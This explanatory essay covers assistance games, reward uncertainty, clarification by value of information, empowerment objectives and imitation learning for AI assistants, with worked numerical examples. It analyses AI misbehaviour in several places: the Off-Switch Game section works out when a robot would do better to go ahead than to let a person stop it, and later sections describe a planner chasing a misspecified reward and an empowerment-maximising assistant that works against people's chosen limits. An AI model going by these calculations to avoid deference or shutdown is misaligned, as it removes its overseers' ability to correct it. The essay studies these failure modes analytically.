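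An assistant deciding when to ask about a person's goal has to consider timing as well as its own uncertainty. If it waits too long, it is little help, but if it commits too early to the wrong goal, it can incur a large penalty, as *MindZero* (2026) notes of a block-building task. A predictor's probabilities may indicate how uncertain it is, but they don't show whether an answer would be worth having.

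### Why keep a distribution over rewards

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same world and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the machine's, and θ stands for what the person wants. The machine starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the machine can act optimally using only the current state and this distribution.

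Suppose the commuter is travelling and asks the machine for a hot drink. In its records, half of travellers order coffee and half order tea. A drink she likes is worth 10 to her, a drink she doesn't like is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. The table gives the average result of each choice.

| What explains the records | Bring either drink | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Half of travellers like only coffee and half like only tea | 5 | 9 |
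| All travellers like both and choose at random each time | 10 | 9 |

The machine should ask if the first explanation is right, where asking gains 4, and bring a drink if the second is, where asking loses 1. A single policy cloned from the records gives coffee and tea a probability of 50% each in both cases, so the machine can't use it to tell them apart. It would need a distribution over rewards, which separates its ignorance about the traveller from the traveller's own randomness.

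A better predictor could recover some of this information without a goal variable. If it were trained on each traveller's whole history, it could use one of her orders to predict the next under the first explanation, but not under the second. The engineers could measure how much one more observation would change its forecast, and use that as a sign of how much it had left to learn about her. However, this only measures uncertainty about what she will do, and her orders can look the same whether she chooses coffee out of habit or because she dislikes tea.

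The same arithmetic can give a machine a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting her decide is worth 6 if she always allows a good plan and blocks a bad one. If she makes the wrong call 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5, but if she is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by going ahead. A robot that is certain the plan is good also gains nothing by deferring. The robot therefore has a reason to defer only when it is suitably uncertain about the plan and the person is fairly reliable.

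### Teaching a machine that is watching

Someone who knows that a machine is learning from her can get a better result by acting differently than she would alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.52 and a paperclip at 0.48. If she makes two staples, as she would alone, the robot infers that she probably strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

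A machine that doesn't expect people to teach can be impossible to correct, even if the right goal is among those it considers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. If the person wants the first shape, she puts a block at the side. The robot calculates that someone who wanted the second shape would have done this half the time, so it treats the move as only weak evidence for the first. If it had given the second shape a probability of 70%, it lowers that only to 54% and finishes the wrong shape. Putting a block on top wouldn't help her, because the robot would then complete the second shape by adding the block at the side.

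Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that interprets moves as deliberate signals. It infers that a block at the side means the first shape, because anyone who wanted the second would have put the block on top to make that clear. Other researchers have worried that this reasoning goes wrong when people aren't trying to send signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still makes the robot more responsive to what people do.

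Assistance games also assume that people know their own reward. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* objects that people often don't know whether they like a food such as durian until they have tried it. A machine that ignores this can learn almost nothing. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people moving around a grid with 25 possible rewards. When the observer wrongly assumed that a person had finished learning, the probability it gave to the true reward ended barely above the initial 4%.

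### Assistance games with too many goals to list

The *Post-mortem* reports that assistance games were never widely adopted, partly because they were too hard to apply to large models. Earlier games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints.

Their assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a network that predicts the blueprint by giving each type of block a probability at every location in the grid. The network also predicts the person's next action. During training, the assistant uses both predictions to search ahead for helpful moves, and the simulator supplies the true blueprint to check the block predictions against. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants that had no blueprint predictor. One continued the person's building when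 it could confidently predict the next move, and the other was trained further to copy an expert human assistant. These tests used a simulated person as the builder.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 245 |
| Predicts the person's next moves | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also trained to copy an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

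Ordinary reinforcement learning did little better than copying, and its best version built about 7% of the house in a similar test. Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to copy an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it broke the remaining misplaced blocks after they had broken one or two. The comparison with copying was somewhat unfair because there were only nine recorded sessions of the expert assistant, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation with access to the true goals during training.

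AssistanceZero worked just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and had the network choose actions directly. So the finished assistant didn't need to plan with its predicted blueprint, although its network may still have used that information internally. An explicit goal can therefore matter more for training an assistant than for running one. But a network that has learned to score well in an assistance game may not have learned to reason about its uncertainty, so it might not defer when it should in situations unlike those it trained on.

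Language models allow a different approach, since they can describe possible goals in ordinary words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method in which a model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, estimates how much they would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking. On cooking tasks with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences when its prompt included example users, and about 50% when it didn't. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

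The users in these tests were also language models, so real people's answers may be less helpful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into improving the answer rather than checking whether the request was clear.

An assistant can also leave the final decision to the person. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that only suggests actions and infers the person's reward and biases from how they respond. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, people got more reward with this assistant than with systems that learned a reward and then acted for them.

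Some limits will remain however good the models become. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient algorithms for a person and a machine that repeatedly play the same kind of game. Over many rounds, the pair approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

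### Increasing someone's influence instead

An assistant might also help people without inferring any reward, by making their actions count for more. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train one to maximise

average of Σₜ γᵗ·I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action, s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, and I is *mutual information*, which measures how much the action reveals about that later state. Researchers call this kind of influence *empowerment*. Suppose the commuter is equally likely to turn left to the café or right to the bakery. Her turn determines where she ends up, so it carries 1 bit of information. If scaffolding forces her to the café whichever way she turns, it carries none. A machine that cleared the scaffolding would restore the missing bit without knowing which shop she prefers.

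The assistant learns to estimate this from two direct predictors of the future, only one of which receives the person's action. Its reward at each step is

log [P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ)]

If the predictor that takes her right turn as input assigns the bakery a probability of 1 and the other predictor assigns it 0.5, the reward is log 2. So prediction alone gives a planner something to maximise, but that quantity is influence rather than the person's own reward.

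In one test, a simulated person had to reach a goal on a grid while the assistant moved obstacles. With two obstacles, the new method did about as well as AvE, an earlier influence-based method. In the harder versions, with up to ten obstacles, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than moving at random. In the other test, the assistant played Overcooked, a kitchen game, with a cloned human policy. The table gives the average reward.

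| Kitchen | New method | Inferred reward | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred a reward was hardly better than random in two of them and much worse in the third, so it was a weak baseline. The results show that influence can be a useful objective, but not that inferring rewards is a mistake.

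Myers and colleagues also prove that greater influence raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that she could eventually reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It also assumes that every possible goal is equally likely, so the guarantee applies to an average over all of them. But the commuter has only her own goals, and the assistant may improve her chances of reaching places she will never want to visit.

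People sometimes want fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after deciding to have a child. An assistant that maximised the family's influence might work against that decision. The measure of influence also depends on how the person currently behaves. If the commuter turns left 98% of the time, her turn can carry at most 0.14 bits of information, however different the two shops are. The assistant would score higher if she became less predictable, whether or not she wanted that.

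Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximising a person's influence can choose an interface that controls only irrelevant details over one that lets her achieve every goal she might have. For example, a panel with 1,024 lighting patterns offers 10 bits of influence, while a panel with one button for coffee and one for tea offers only 1. Swapping the wires behind the two drink buttons would still leave 1 bit, although each button would now bring the wrong drink. They conclude that useful guarantees have to start from whether people can attain their goals. Measuring that requires a list of possible goals and a model of how someone would pursue each one, which is much of what maximising influence was meant to avoid.

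Helping one person can reduce someone else's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that a bystander lost influence in 27 to 96% of the grid worlds they generated, depending on the conditions.

The most practical version so far is a coding assistant. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, reason that programmers have little influence when they are typing something predictable. They therefore train the assistant to write the predictable part and then stop. For each training example they choose the longest stretch i of the programmer's own text for which

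−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

where π̂ is an ordinary language model. In their user study η was 4, so the stretch ended before its total probability fell below 1 in 16. Of 18 programmers, 78% said they would prefer this assistant to an untrained model that wrote up to 20 tokens at a time. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and programmers accepted 8.1% of them compared with 6.2%.

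This is a good use of a direct predictor's uncertainty, because handing control back to the programmer causes little disruption. The assistant doesn't need to identify why the next line is hard to predict. But it would still complete a predictable mistake, such as a bug that programmers often write.

### Copying people as a safety strategy

Imitation appeals to people who worry about a machine maximising the wrong reward. A good copy of a careful person mostly acts as that person would. Because it isn't trying to maximise a score, it doesn't search for strange actions that score well only because the reward is wrong. A copy of the commuter would not go to a closed café for an imaginary reward of 1,000, as a planner might.

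This safety depends on the copy being accurate. Suppose a shopkeeper answers half her letters in English and half in Welsh, and a network has learned to write good English but poor Welsh. A cloned policy would match her proportions and answer half the letters in poor Welsh. A learner that had inferred she finds English replies acceptable could write every reply in English.

Engineers also have to choose whom to copy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that nobody wants a robot that watches people making coffee and comes to want coffee for itself. A perfect copy of the commuter would walk to the café and drink the coffee. To build a helpful machine by imitation, engineers need recordings of a good assistant, which are much rarer than recordings of people going about their lives.

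A perfect copy of a good assistant would repeat that assistant's mistakes. A system that copied doctors would miss the diseases that doctors miss. If it found a better treatment, further training would push it back towards the usual one, because departing from what doctors do increases the loss. Imitation is most useful where people already do a job well and the aim is to do more of it.

Engineers can combine the two approaches by starting from the copy's probabilities and adjusting them with a reward:

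π(a | s) ∝ π_copy(a | s)·exp(r(s, a)/λ)

Here r is the estimated value of the action, and λ sets how strongly the machine sticks to the copy. Suppose the copy turns left at the corner 98% of the time, and a planner that accounts for the scaffolding estimates that r is 5 higher for turning right. With λ = 1, the machine turns right 75% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues used a related method, which combines a cloned policy with search, to simulate the people in their Minecraft game. After ten minutes, the cloned policy alone had built 41% of a house and the combination had built 75%, close to the 80% that real people built. The combination predicted people's individual moves only slightly less accurately than the cloned policy alone.

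The copy's probabilities give some protection against errors in the reward. With λ = 1, an action that the commuter would take once in a billion times needs an estimated advantage of about 21 to become as likely as her usual one. But an imaginary reward of 1,000 would far exceed that threshold. A larger λ would give more protection but keep the machine closer to her mistakes.
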